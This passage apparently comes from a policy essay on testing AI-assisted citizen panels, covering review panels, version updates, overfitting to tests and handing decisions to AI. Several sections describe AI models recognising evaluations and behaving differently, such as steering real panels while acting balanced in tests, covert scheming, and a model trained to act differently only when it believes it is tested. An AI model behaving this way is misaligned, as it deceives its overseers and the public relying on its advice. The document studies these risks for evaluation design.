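Reviewers can still mistake persuasion for improvement. When Carro and colleagues put similar AI judges together, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in diverse groups, which is a reason to recruit varied fresh panels. What both recommendations leave out can also mislead a fresh panel. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites an experiment in which many judges went wrong because a single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

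If two sides disagree because one cares more about shopkeepers' incomes and the other about children's lungs, there is no error to find, and a fresh panel's choice is simply another verdict. The review also examines only disagreements, so it misses mistakes that both kinds of panel make. Organisers should therefore send some matching verdicts to experts as well. The review works only on questions that fresh panels can understand, which excludes many where AI help would be most valuable.

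### New versions and training for the test

A test result applies to a particular version of an AI system with particular instructions. Developers may replace that version before the organisers finish analysing their data, and repeating the whole experiment for every update would be too expensive.

Organisers should compare each new version with the original human results, not only with the previous version. If every update may move the adoption rate by up to 5 points, four updates could move it by 20, even though each passed its own test. Organisers should also repeat the human panels when the facts or public opinion have changed. As a cheap first check, they could give the old and new versions the same members' written opinions and compare the resulting drafts. Large differences would justify new panels, but members might still react differently to the two versions even if the drafts were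 similar.

Repeated testing can also lead to overfitting, where a developer ends up with a system that suits the test and little else. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each of which truly raises the adoption rate by 12 points, and tests each with 100 panels of each kind. There is about a 67% chance that at least one version will appear to be within 2 points of the reference rate. If the developer releases that version and reports only its result, the city will believe the problem has been solved.

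Training a system directly on the reference verdicts would be worse, because it could learn to reproduce them without learning how to help people deliberate. Redwood Research recommends checking improvements on different tests from those used to choose the improvements. A city could let developers practise on transport questions and keep its housing questions secret. It would also need to replace the secret questions regularly, since developers learn something about them from every published result.

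### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Hundreds of panels discussing the same road charge in the same month, with identical ballots, would be a fairly obvious clue. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that the resulting error can go in either direction. A model might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it infers that its actions have no real consequences. For example, an AI drafter might give balanced advice in the experiment but steer real panels, or it might propose barring suburban residents in the experiment only because it has concluded that the city is fictional.

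AI companies report signs that models recognise when they are being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic's published report on Claude Opus 4.7 found that the model mentioned it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The paper also cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

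OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. In a separate post, OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in what a model writes. If a new version makes fewer of these remarks, it may be recognising tests less often or just mentioning them less.

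It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Researchers have also trained a model to write code in a distinctive style only when it believes it is being tested. The style reveals this belief even when the model's written reasoning does not mention it.

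A city's best precaution is to test the AI system in real use. It could run the comparison during genuine consultations on many questions over a year, with the system set up exactly as it would be afterwards. Panel members would also take the decision more seriously. But the city would have to review every recommendation before acting on it, and it could not safely test a system this way if it already suspected that system of giving dangerous advice.

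### Handing decisions to AI

Some safety researchers expect that people will eventually have to let AI systems make many decisions without checking them. One influential proposal for doing so safely requires the AI system to be more capable than the people it replaces in every respect that matters to the task. It must also be at least as trustworthy, meaning that its behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour afterwards. To justify trust, developers could show that the tests resemble the real task and that the system is not merely pretending to share their aims. Critics add that even a system that isn't pretending could fail, because good behaviour on familiar problems does not guarantee good moral reasoning about new ones.

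In a post, Redwood Research asks for AI systems that match the judgement of the best human experts in AI safety and remain open to correction by people. The systems must also try hard on confusing, open-ended work that nobody can check, and keep doing so through the equivalent of decades of human labour. Redwood assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming and any effects of the systems recognising that they are being tested, which are two of the hardest problems. It also wants people to keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how the world should be governed.

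An equivalence result for AI-assisted panels would support such a case only modestly. It would show that AI help had not distorted human judgement on a range of contested questions, which is some evidence that the system gives good advice. It would not show how the system would behave when no panel can overrule it, or whether a panel of AI agents would reach the same conclusions. The result would be more useful for the decisions that Redwood Research wants people to keep, because people will probably make those decisions with AI help.

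Both proposals compare AI with the available human alternative, which may be far from ideal. In the road-charge example, AI-assisted panels reach divergent outcomes more often than reference panels but slightly less often than ordinary ones. A city that can afford nine-day panels has a reason to prefer them, but one that would otherwise hold a one-day panel may be slightly safer with AI help.

The case for using that help is also stronger when the decision is easy to reverse. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that people can usually delay and deliberate further when they disagree or the evidence is uncertain. A city could try an AI-assisted panel's proposed road charge for six months, but it should have much better evidence before letting a similar panel decide which neighbourhoods to leave outside the flood defences.
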